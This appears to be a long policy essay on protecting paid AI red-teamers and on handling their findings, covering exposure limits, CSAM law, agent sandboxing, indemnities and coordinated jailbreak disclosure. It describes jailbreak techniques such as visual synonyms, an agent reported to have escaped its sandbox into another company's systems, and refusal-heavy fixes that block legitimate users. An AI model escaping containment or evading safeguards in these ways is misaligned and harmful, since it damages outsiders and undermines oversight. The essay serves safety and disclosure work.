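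The two-hour cap is only an example. Red-teamers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues typically worked with the material for 1.5 hours at a stretch, so two hours a day would not be unusually strict, but nobody has shown that it is safe. A cap also fails if someone works two hours for one operator and another two for its competitor. Participants can count their hours across all their clients without naming those clients, and an operator should accept "I have reached my limit today" as a reason to stop.

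Operators can also change how the material looks and sounds. Content workers in one survey rated speed controls for video and audio 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness on average, but more than a third of those surveyed had the option to turn off video and never used it. It would be better to show images small and in grey by default, with the sound off, and let participants restore the original when they need it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which grey images reduced the burden on moderators without impairing their judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. These tools do little for people who test text. Testers of voice models could read a transcript first and play the recording only when they have to judge its tone.

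Varied assignments relieve monotony as well as distress. Pendse and colleagues take the idea from social work, where researchers recommend giving each worker a mix of cases. A red-teamer could spend the morning on violent threats and the afternoon checking whether a model invents tax rules. The operator has to replace some of the severe work with easier tasks, because adding them to a full workload only lengthens the day.

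Red-teamers may also find it less distressing to use prompts they didn't write. One told Zhang and colleagues that running a prepared list was reassuring because "I didn't come up with this". An operator could use prepared attacks for the most disturbing routine checks and ask people to devise their own only for problems that need new ideas. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a model's good answers as achievements. This would give participants something to be pleased about when an attack fails, and the developer would learn which replies people find supportive.

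### After the work

Actors use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could similarly use a separate computer profile and alias for the work, then close the profile when they finish. They could also think of the malicious user they play as a character separate from themselves. These habits take little effort and are probably harmless, but an operator shouldn't use them to justify longer sessions.

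In a debriefing, participants talk about how the work felt. Other red-teamers are often the best people to talk to, because they don't need an explanation of why someone is upset about a conversation with a machine. The operator should make attendance voluntary and exclude anyone who decides on their future work. Participants don't need to repeat the worst details. One worker in the study by Zhang and colleagues worried that seeking support from loved ones would cause "second-hand smoke".

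Some participants will need professional care. Moderators have told researchers that they avoided counsellors because they feared the counsellors would report to their employer, or because they did not want to traumatise them. An outside provider with experience of traumatic material could reduce both fears. Participants should contact the provider directly, and its bills to the operator should not name them. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* recommends giving moderators the kind of trauma education and specialised care that emergency workers receive.

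The care must also be open to contractors and continue after their contracts end. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions were "not for vendors". Kim and colleagues offered free counselling for a week, which may be enough after one short session but not after months of work. A standing network could offer counselling for a year after a participant's last campaign, since people may not notice a problem until the work stops.

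Providing therapy need not be expensive. Suppose 20 people each work 20 hours at $50 an hour, for total fees of $20,000. If a quarter of them need six therapy sessions at $100 each, the care costs $3,000, or 15% of the fees. The true share could be much higher or lower, and a few people may need long treatment, so the operator should insure against large costs rather than limit everyone to six sessions.

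### Noticing harm without surveillance

An operator can't improve conditions if it doesn't know that people are suffering. But Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring well-being can become workplace surveillance, and that companies may fear legal liability if the results are bad. Using cameras to detect sad expressions would also encourage participants to hide their feelings.

Operators can look for signs of psychological harm by monitoring the work. They already know the topic and length of each session and can see which campaigns people decline or leave early. If six of ten participants abandon tests of self-harm images while one in ten abandons other tests, something is probably wrong with that campaign. The operator can shorten the sessions or change how the images are displayed without asking anyone to explain why they left.

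An independent organisation can add short anonymous surveys about sleep, distress and pressure to continue. It should give the operator only group results, and only for groups large enough to hide each person's answers. In a group of three, a manager might guess who reported nightmares. Even in a larger group, a manager may be able to work out one person's score by comparing the averages from just before and just after that person leaves. The organisation could avoid this by combining results over several campaigns.

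The company should also survey people who have left, perhaps one month and six months after their last session. Otherwise the results may improve only because the most distressed people have left. Low use of counselling is poor evidence that everyone is well. The organisers of one red-teaming event called it safe because nobody had used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may need help and not seek it. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, all nine red-teamers said they had access to professional support, but only five used it.

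Participants can keep a more detailed record for themselves. Pendse and colleagues describe a method from journalism in which people learn how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body. Someone who notices that they are drinking more or missing deadlines can then take a break. This record should belong to the participant, and the operator should have no right to see it.

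### Why consent is not enough

Someone might object that red-teamers are adults who know what the work involves and can leave if they dislike it. This objection has some merit, because many of the Korean participants valued the chance to confront a prejudice that had hurt them, and forbidding them to do so would have been patronising.

But consenting to a risk does not mean consenting to more of it than necessary. A roofer who agrees to work at a height is still entitled to a harness. Warnings do not remove the hazard. The Korean participants had received explicit warnings and could stop with full pay, yet their distress rose sharply. Enthusiasm is also a poor sign that someone is unharmed, since most of these participants still wanted a longer session.

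Safeguards that improve conditions for everyone, such as turning off sound by default or paying for a counsellor, rarely conflict with freedom of choice. Daily limits do restrict people, including some who could safely work longer and want the money. They are justified for severe material because participants who are tired or absorbed in an attack may not recognise when to stop. An operator should be willing to relax a limit if better evidence shows that it is too strict.

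### What automation leaves for people

The other common objection is that software will soon do the unpleasant work. Automated attackers can already write and send far more prompts than people can, and classifiers can grade many of the answers. Using them can considerably reduce participants' exposure to disturbing material, especially for routine checks that a known fault has stayed fixed.

Eleven of the 15 red-teamers in *Organization Matters* had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Tools have improved since, so this is weak evidence about what they can do now. Even with better tools, people may have to label harmful material to train a classifier before it can protect anyone. Those labellers often work for outside contractors, so an operator can reduce its own participants' exposure while increasing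 someone else's.

Pendse and colleagues expect the work left to people to become more disturbing, because software will handle the familiar cases. Suppose a participant reads 1,000 answers a week, of which 100 are severe. If a classifier removes 800 harmless answers, the same 100 severe answers make up half of the remaining 200, instead of a tenth of the original total. If the operator then fills the participant's week with five such batches, they will read 500 severe answers, five times as many as before.

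The operator could instead let the classifier record answers that clearly match a known type of severe harm, and ask people to check a small sample. If the classifier handled 80 of the 100 severe answers and people checked 8 of those, a participant would see 28. Some errors would go unnoticed, so the operator would need a larger sample for new models and unfamiliar kinds of harm. To show that automation has protected people, the operator could publish the hours that participants and outside labellers spent with severe material before and after automation was introduced.

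## Material that is illegal or dangerous to handle

The operator has to control what participants produce, where it goes and who sees it, because some material is a crime to possess or could help a stranger make a weapon. Counselling can help someone who has read disturbing material, and consent can make it fair to show it to them, but neither addresses these legal and safety risks. Tests of AI agents can also damage the systems of people who never agreed to take part.

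### When possession is the crime

Possessing or creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be a crime whatever the purpose, unlike most offences, where it matters why someone acted. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call these "strict-liability cases" and warn that even submitting the evidence in a report may be illegal. The term usually refers to offences that require no guilty state of mind. US law does require knowledge, but someone who deliberately tests whether a model will make such an image knows what they are doing.

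The federal statute in govinfo's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* applies to anyone who knowingly produces, distributes, receives or possesses certain sexual images of minors. It covers computer-generated pictures and attempts to make them, even if the child depicted does not exist, and it has no exception for testing. People who possess fewer than three images have a defence if they promptly destroy the images or report them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them.

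This defence does not suit red-teaming well. It covers possession but not production, so it may not help the person who typed the prompt. An image model that returns four pictures at once can exceed the limit in one response. A participant who attaches a picture to a finding, as they would for any other fault, has let someone else see it and may have distributed it. Someone who asks for an innocent picture and receives an illegal one has probably not produced it knowingly, but if they keep it after looking at it, they possess it knowingly.

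A recent US ruling on AI-generated child abuse images changes little for testers. *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026), a summary by the Illinois State Bar Association, reports that on 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing such images, which the defendant had allegedly made with AI. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) explains that the ruling protects private possession at home only if the images depict no real person and never leave the house. A red-teamer's images normally pass through a developer's servers, so they don't meet the second condition.

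Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test for CSAM. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but it does not protect testers from federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress could pass a narrow safe harbour. The safe harbour might cover only people whom a company employs or has under contract, to stop offenders from posing as testers. Depending on the wording, this limit could exclude participants in an intermediary network, who may have no contract with the developer.

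### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has begun to create an exception. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that existing law either blocked companies from testing models for CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can also cover offences involving extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and written guides to abusing children. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the government does not appear to have made any regulations yet, and nobody can rely on the defence until it does.

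Under the Act, the government may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. It may also make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK AI Security Institute expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities (*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). The institute is helping to design conditions that will prevent leaks, set limits on the testing and protect researchers' well-being. Freelancers working from home would probably struggle to meet these conditions. An operator that wanted to use outside participants would need an authorisation that clearly covered contractors, and perhaps a supervised room for them to work in.

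The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying something made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It covers "information in electronic form", so a stored prompt that reliably produces CSAM might count. An operator could then be at risk for keeping a participant's prompt, even after deleting every image.

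### What operators should tell participants

An operator should forbid participants from generating, or trying to generate, sexual images of children unless the law clearly permits the work. The instructions for every campaign that involves images or video should state this ban, because a conscientious participant may otherwise assume that the worst harm is the most important to test. The operator should also get legal advice on written material, since some countries criminalise certain texts too.

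Operators can leave this work to specialists. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, offers developers child-safety sessions, described in its *Red teaming for AI companies*. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation. Specialists must follow the same law, however, and Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises companies to keep even realistic tests legal.

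A proxy test uses lawful material to estimate whether a model could produce unlawful material. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can also produce sexual images of children. A developer can check for each ability separately without creating anything illegal. If the model has both, the developer has reason to worry but still doesn't know whether its safeguards would stop a determined offender.

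A reassuring result is less reliable, because a model may need very little training material to retain a dangerous ability. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary work her team filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children. The model could still combine that concept with another and draw a child wearing glasses.

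Participants may encounter CSAM even when nobody is testing for it, so they need instructions before they start. An operator could write:

> If you see anything that may be a sexual image of a child, stop work. Do not save, photograph, copy or send it, and do not try to produce it again. Call the emergency number and give only the session number and the time. A trained staff member will tell you what to do next. We will pay you for the rest of the session.

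The person who answers a participant's report of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must know the law in the participant's country, including whether the participant should delete the image or leave it for the police. Running the model in a remote session is safer because it leaves no files on the participant's computer. But the operator may then have a copy in its own session recordings, and it can't simply delete everything. In the United States, companies that report CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children must preserve the report for a year. The operator should lock the recording immediately and let its legal team arrange the report, so that ordinary reviewers never open the recording.

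Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found guidance on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in only one, the AI Incident Database. In one instance, Google directed researchers to a separate form for illegal content. The comparison covers published systems, so some companies may give better instructions privately to the people they pay. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built in response, asks about CSAM at the start, directs anyone who answers yes to the appropriate authorities, and doesn't let them submit the material through the tool.

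### Dangerous information, from discovery to storage

Instructions for a biological weapon or a cyberattack are often legal to possess, but they become more dangerous as more people see them. If a virologist on a paid campaign finds a jailbreak and the model begins to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, she should stop once she has enough to show that the safeguard failed. Bounties that reward detailed answers encourage people to continue until they have a complete protocol, so the operator should pay in full for the first clear proof.

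Her finding contains an attack and an answer. Most of the people who handle it need only one of them.

| Person | Attack | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist who found the fault | Yes | Yes, until she submits it |
| Engineer who repairs the safeguard | Yes | No |
| Biologist who rates the danger | No | Yes |
| Campaign manager | No | No, only its category, severity and status |

Limiting access makes a leak less likely. If each person who can open a file independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 12 people (1 − 0.99¹²) and about 3% with three. Separating the tasks also means that a careless engineer could leak the attack but not a pathogen protocol, because the engineer has no access to one.

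The virologist should submit the finding through a system that encrypts it on her device, so that only the assigned reviewers can read it. Email and group chat would leave copies with people who don't need them. She should then delete her own copies, including screenshots and notes, and keep a receipt with the date, category and reference number. She can use the receipt to claim her fee or ask what happened to the finding without keeping anything dangerous.

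Longpre, Zhu and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers. By default, FLARE-AI stores no reports on its servers, and users can create and download reports on their own computers. That makes sense for a public tool, but an operator shouldn't leave a pathogen protocol on a participant's laptop. It should keep such findings in a small store, separate from its ordinary project files, and log every time someone opens one.

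Once a second expert has confirmed the severity and the developer has checked the fix, the operator can usually delete the model's answer, including copies in backups and session recordings. It may need to keep the attack longer to test later models. A cyber finding may become less dangerous once users patch the affected software, so the operator can eventually let more people study it, but there is no equivalent patch for a pathogen protocol.

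Export controls can apply at every stage. Under US rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the same room. Information that is already public is usually exempt, but a model might combine public facts into something new that the exemption may not cover. Before a campaign starts, the operator should check where its participants, reviewers and servers are, and the nationality of anyone who may see controlled material. An operator that waits until there is a finding may have no lawful way to share it with the only expert who understands it.

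### When nobody can check the finding

Too much secrecy also causes harm. An engineer who can't see the attack can't reproduce the fault or tell whether her repair worked. If only one biologist may read the model's answer, nobody will notice when he mistakes a useless protocol for a dangerous one, or the reverse. The developer may then delay a safe model or release a dangerous one.

When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that this slows the work and that Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Strict rules can therefore stop lawful tests as well as unlawful ones when people can't tell what is allowed.

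An operator can avoid some of this by naming a deputy for every role and giving a second expert access to each severe finding. It should also set a deadline, perhaps two working days, for answering access requests. Someone outside the campaign could review any finding stored for a month without a repair. If the reviewer discovers that the engineer responsible for the repair never received the attack, then the operator has kept the attack secret but left users exposed to the fault.

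### Agents that can harm outsiders

A chatbot's dangerous answer does no damage until someone uses it, but an agent with tools can send an email, delete a file or access another company's computer before the participant has read what it did. Red-teamers deliberately provoke such behaviour, sometimes in models with their safeguards turned off, so an operator should assume that some agents will try to do things nobody intended.

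In July 2026, an OpenAI agent entered Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the agent used two OpenAI models to escape its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and that it also entered other systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation. The incident did not involve a paid network, but an operator that gives participants similar agents creates a similar risk.

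The operator should start by isolating the agent. It can provide imitation websites, invented customers and passwords that work nowhere else, with no route to the internet unless the test requires one. People who did not build the environment should try to escape from it before the campaign, and again whenever the operator introduces a more capable model, which may be able to escape an environment that contained earlier ones.

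Monitoring must run outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't alter the records. A participant can't do all the monitoring by watching a screen, because if one person runs three agents that each take 20 actions a minute, an action occurs every second on average. Software should block dangerous actions and leave the participant to judge the doubtful ones. The operator also needs its own staff on duty whenever agents are running, since a participant may not recognise an escape.

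The company should set the rules for stopping before the test begins. An agent should lose the ability to act as soon as it contacts an outside system, uses a real password or tampers with its monitoring. It should also be stopped if the monitoring fails, because nobody can then tell what it is doing. Participants need a stop button that works without anyone's approval, and the company should pay them in full even if they press it over a false alarm.

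Gray Swan has described some of these precautions. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the company and outside testers try to escape from its simulated environments, and that it monitors agents for signs of a breakout, such as the use of a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). The Arena's rules also require a human participant to drive each agent. This is the company's own account from October 2026. To judge it, an outsider would need to know who tested the environments, which models they used and whether any escaped. Monitoring may detect a breakout only after the agent has reached someone else's system.

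Gray Swan's ban on people who ignore a misbehaving agent is reasonable if participants are trained to notice the problem and have a reliable way to stop the agent. Otherwise, the ban would mainly punish people for the company's poor preparation.

### Who pays when the rules were not enough

If a participant follows every instruction but the agent finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox and damages a hospital's booking system, the operator should bear the cost. The operator chose the test, built or approved the environment and expected to profit from the results. It can also buy insurance and improve the next test, whereas the participant could do little to prevent the damage. The hospital should not have to prove which employee made a mistake before it gets help.

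The contract should therefore include an indemnity, which is the operator's promise to cover the participant's losses. It should cover legal defence, settlements, damages and any income the participant loses while dealing with the case. The operator should pay legal bills as they arrive, because someone who has to find $50,000 for a defence gains little from a promise to repay it two years later. The indemnity must also outlast the contract, since a victim may take months to discover who caused the damage.

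Indemnifying a large group is affordable even when one claim would ruin an individual. If each of 200 participants has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of facing a $500,000 claim, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, or $500 per person. About 82% of years would have no claims, but any other year would cost at least $500,000. A small intermediary should therefore buy insurance and check that the policy doesn't exclude AI agents or deliberate attacks on software. If it can't get enough cover, the developer should guarantee the indemnity.

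An operator may worry that an indemnity will make participants careless, so the indemnity can exclude anyone who knowingly breaks an important rule, such as by deliberately connecting an isolated agent to the internet. It should still cover honest mistakes, because tired people make them and the operator sets the schedule. Someone independent should decide disputed cases, and the operator should keep paying for the participant's legal defence until they do. Even when the participant is at fault, the operator should compensate the victim first and then recover what it fairly can, because it gave the participant access.

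An intermediary and a developer can divide the cost according to what each controlled. The intermediary should pay more if the sandbox was weak, and the developer should pay more if it concealed that it had turned off a safeguard. Neither the participant nor the victim should have to wait for them to agree, so both companies can promise to cover the full loss and settle their shares later. They should also help victims identify the source of an attack by keeping reliable logs and staffing a contact point that outsiders can reach at any hour.

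Promising to pay for the consequences doesn't make it acceptable for an operator to assign illegal work. An indemnity can't keep a participant out of prison, and courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay a criminal fine. A participant who accidentally receives CSAM needs a lawyer immediately, at the operator's expense, and a written statement explaining the work to the police.

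## Acting on what participants find

Storing a finding safely does not help the model's users unless someone acts on it. Someone has to confirm the fault, judge its severity, repair it or decide to accept it, and tell the participant what happened. An intermediary can do only part of this because the developer controls the model, but it can make sure the finding reaches someone who can act, and it can notice when nobody acts.

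| Step | What the operator owes | Sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | A reply from a person, with a case number and the date of the next update | Silence, or only an automated message |
| Reproduction | Repeated attempts on the same model version and settings | "Could not reproduce" after one or two tries |
| Severity rating | Written reasons, using a published scale | A label with no explanation |
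| Assignment | A named person who can change the model or delay its release | The report passes from team to team |
| Decision | A fix, or a signed and dated reason for accepting the risk | Closure as "out of scope" |
| Retest | New variations as well as the original attack | The fault returns in the next model |
| Reply | An explanation of the outcome | A silent fix |

### From receipt to reply

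Even a very serious report may get no human reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported in October 2025 to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have been disorganised, but the paper also cites legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting a risk because the record could later help someone sue them for negligence. An intermediary can weaken that incentive by keeping its own dated record of the report, whether or not the developer answers.

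That record should give separate dates for a report's delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and repair, as Syed and Khan (2026) recommend in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*. An operator that counted every delivered report as "handled" could look efficient without fixing anything.

Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. Even he finds that developers dispute how severe a problem is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. He and Barton-Cooper have had to use personal contacts to reach the right teams. Few participants have such contacts, so an intermediary's contract should name someone at the developer with authority to act, and someone more senior to approach after a missed deadline.

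A developer doesn't have to fix every fault that participants find. Majumdar and colleagues think organisations benefit from knowing about risks they choose not to address. A developer might reasonably tolerate a trick that makes a model swear, particularly if the fix would also stop the model from writing realistic dialogue. But someone should sign that decision, give reasons and set a date to review it, since the same fault may matter more once the model can send emails.

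Ruling a finding "out of scope" is a poor substitute for such a decision. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting faults. Of the 11 vendors that mentioned jailbreaks, only 3 accepted them as eligible. Vendors that excluded AI faults most often argued that a fault had no demonstrable security impact or was expected behaviour. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning is sensible for data theft, but a user who gets help with a weapon can hurt other people.

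A company can decline to pay for a kind of report and still act on it. Microsoft excludes content problems in AI systems from its bounties but accepts reports of them through the same portal, under the heading "AI derived harm". When an operator closes a finding as out of scope, it should say what the finding is out of scope for and who is now handling it.

Microsoft also promises to tell researchers when it has fixed a flaw, and warns them that payment doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed. Without such a message, a participant whose attack stops working can't tell whether the developer repaired the fault, blocked her exact words or restricted her account. She also can't help check the repair.

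### Where software practice fits poorly

Some AI faults fit ordinary security practice well. In the study by Piao and colleagues, every vendor that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it. If an agent reveals another customer's records, the fault is obvious. Jailbreaks and harmful answers are harder to handle this way, partly because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

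Suppose an attack works one time in five, and each attempt is independent. An engineer who tries it three times has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing it fail every time, and may then close the report. With 20 attempts, that chance falls to about 1%.

Confirming a fix takes even more attempts. If 20 attempts on the repaired model all fail, the attack could still work up to 14% of the time, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 failures, the upper limit is about 1%. If the attack does work 1% of the time, someone who automated 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator should therefore report how many times it tried the attack, as well as whether it worked.

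The developer also needs to know exactly what the participant tested. In the FLARE-AI study by Longpre and colleagues, developers said they need the model's version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Developers can also change a hosted model without showing users a new version number, so an attack that worked on Monday may not be reproducible on Friday. During a campaign, the developer can prevent this by keeping a fixed copy of the model until it has reviewed every finding.

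Syed and Khan propose a useful test for software flaws. The attack must work on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one, and a harmless comparison must not produce the same result. For a jailbreak, the comparison could be the same forbidden request without the attack. If the model answers the plain request too, the participant has found a missing safeguard, which needs a different repair. Someone testing an AI model would have to compare success rates instead of single results.

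People may also disagree about whether a finding is a fault. A server that reveals a password has clearly failed, but a model that explains how to pick a lock may be helping a locksmith or a burglar. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teamers define what counts as harmful through their choices of prompts, categories and measures. An engineer who closes a report as "expected behaviour" may therefore be making policy without realising it, and should send the question to whoever is responsible for policy.

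Fixes are often partial. A filter that blocks one wording may miss a paraphrase, so it helps to look for the type of attack behind an example. Ahmad and colleagues describe how red-teamers used "visual synonyms" to get past the existing defences in OpenAI's DALL-E systems and produce sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened its defences against the whole category before release.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. That is a good reason to accept reports, but acting on them won't necessarily make the model secure. Research by one of these two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested. A developer can also make an attack fail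 by refusing far more requests, including legitimate ones, so the retest should measure how often the model refuses ordinary users.

A fault repaired in one model may return in the next, because the new model doesn't automatically inherit every correction. Rerunning the old prompts will catch some of these faults. The operator should also pay the person who found the original fault to test the new model for a few hours, since she may recognise a variation that the old prompts would miss.

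### One report for several developers

A jailbreak may be transferable, meaning that it also works on other developers' models. Products built on a vulnerable model can have the same flaw, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that one flaw could spread quietly across dozens of them. Yet researchers who report a flaw often tell only one developer, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

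In 2025, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, led a proposal to change this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. More than 30 researchers supported it, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Its three main measures, according to MIT News, are a standard form for flaw reports, infrastructure at large AI companies for outsiders who disclose flaws, and a system for sharing flaws between developers. The proposal also called for developers to report what they had done about the flaws, according to Stanford HAI. This would let outsiders see whether a company acts on the reports it receives.

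FLARE-AI, which Longpre and others presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, puts part of the proposal into practice. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only 3 allowed anonymous reports, 9 offered a way to make a report public, and 8 had some process for coordinating with other organisations. Those 8 included systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A company that has a coordination process may therefore not use it to warn its rivals about jailbreaks.

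The forms also differed in length. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while one run by MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The team tried to satisfy both by requiring only six answers and showing further questions when they are relevant. For example, someone who says a malicious person could exploit the flaw gets questions about how. The software turns the answers into a structured report that other software can read. It then suggests developers, security agencies and databases that may need the report,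 and the finder chooses who receives it.

Adoption of FLARE-AI has only begun. At its release on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to engage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but advising on a reporting form is much easier than fixing the flaws people report. The researchers tested early versions by asking security researchers to report flaws they had already found, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. An article carried by traeai cites Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, as saying that managing a flood of minor reports can be a serious challenge for such schemes.

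An intermediary could ease that problem by confirming findings before sending them. It could also use FLARE-AI's format immediately, even if it has to deliver the reports itself.

### A jailbreak that works on three models

Suppose a participant in an intermediary network finds a universal jailbreak in developer A's model and suspects that it also works on models from B and C. Her permission covers only A's model, so she shouldn't try it on the others from her own account. Instead, the intermediary tests it through programmes that B and C run, using a forbidden but harmless request so that a success produces nothing dangerous.

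| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The participant reports the jailbreak. The intermediary acknowledges it and tells A the same day. |
| 3 February | A second tester succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts on A's model. The intermediary confirms that the attack also works on B's and C's. |
| 4 February | The intermediary warns B and C and proposes 5 May for publication, 90 days later. |
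| 8 February | Each developer must have named someone responsible. The intermediary telephones any that has not. |
| 11 February | All three developers block the known wording and monitor for variations. |
| 4 March | A and B offer fixes. The participant, who is paid for the retest, finds a variation that still works on B's model. |
| 18 March | B closes the gap. C has reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to 5% but can't eliminate it. |
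| 5 May | The intermediary and the participant publish a summary without the working attack. |

If a developer ignores the warning, the intermediary can ask the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University for help. The centre has coordinated repairs between software companies since 1988.

Waiting for A to finish its repair before telling anyone else would be simpler, but it would leave B's and C's users exposed. If there were a 1% chance each day that a criminal discovered the same attack, the risk over a 30-day delay would be 26%. Warning more people makes a leak more likely, so the intermediary should send the attack only to a verified security contact. Syed and Khan would require such a contact, and a reason to think the recipient is affected, before adding anyone to a case. They would allow a private warning based on incomplete evidence if a person has reviewed the warning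 and it states what is uncertain, but they would require stronger evidence for publication.

A's contract could stop the warning altogether. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the confidentiality terms of two bounty programmes for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without consent. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". If A's contract had similar terms, the intermediary would need A's permission to warn B and C. A might refuse because it doesn't want competitors to know about the fault, or because it sees no reason to let them benefit from tests it paid for.

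The intermediary can settle this before the campaign with a clause such as:

> If the intermediary reasonably believes that a fault in the first developer's model also affects a second developer's model, it may send the second developer the attack, the conditions in which it works and a severity rating. It will not name the first developer or reveal that developer's unreleased features or any dangerous answer from its model. The intermediary will give the first developer 24 hours' notice but does not need its consent.

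In the example, the notice period runs from 3 to 4 February. The participant's contract needs a matching exception so that she can answer technical questions from B and C through the intermediary.

If every client signs the same clause, A will also receive warnings about faults that B and C paid to find. A developer that still objects could take its business to a less demanding intermediary, so the clause would work better as an industry standard. Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 shows that openness is possible. It requires no NDA and lets researchers send the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an agreement to share this kind of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use that agreement.

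### Deadlines and indefinite secrecy

A fixed publication date gives a developer a reason to act. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues, which found that disclosure led software companies to release patches much faster. An indefinite NDA removes that pressure and prevents customers from learning that a product they use has a serious fault.

Keeping a flaw secret while it is being fixed doesn't guarantee that users are safe. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, released fixes for two serious flaws. Amazon's cloud business reported that attackers had tried to exploit them before the public disclosure, though it was uncertain whether any attempt had succeeded on real systems. If attackers already know about a flaw, an operator may need to warn users earlier than planned.

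But the evidence on deadlines comes from software that companies could patch. C's developers may work hard for 90 days and find that the attack still works 5% of the time. An attacker who made 20 attempts would then have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Publishing the attack on 5 May would harm C's users when C doesn't know how to solve the problem. The problem is worse for a model whose weights people can download, because the developer can't repair copies that are already on other people's computers.

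The summary and the working attack should have separate publication dates. The summary should appear on time even if there is no full fix. It can name the affected models, describe the type of harm, give the dates of each company's response and explain what customers can do, such as disabling a feature. The attack can stay secret longer if an outside reviewer agrees that publication would do more harm than good. The reviewer should reconsider every 90 days, and C should have to show what it has tried since the last review. A developer that could extend the secrecy on its own would have little reason to finish a fix.

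Even a summary can give attackers a clue. If naming the language an attack works in would reveal most of the method, the summary should leave the language out.

### Credit and anonymity

Credit can lead to other work, which matters to participants who have no permanent job. Microsoft may name people who receive bounties unless they object, and it can also give public credit for reports that don't qualify for payment. An operator should ask participants before naming them.

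In the example, the second tester should also get credit for showing that the jailbreak was reliable. If publication is delayed, the operator can give both testers a letter confirming that they helped find a serious fault, without describing the fault.

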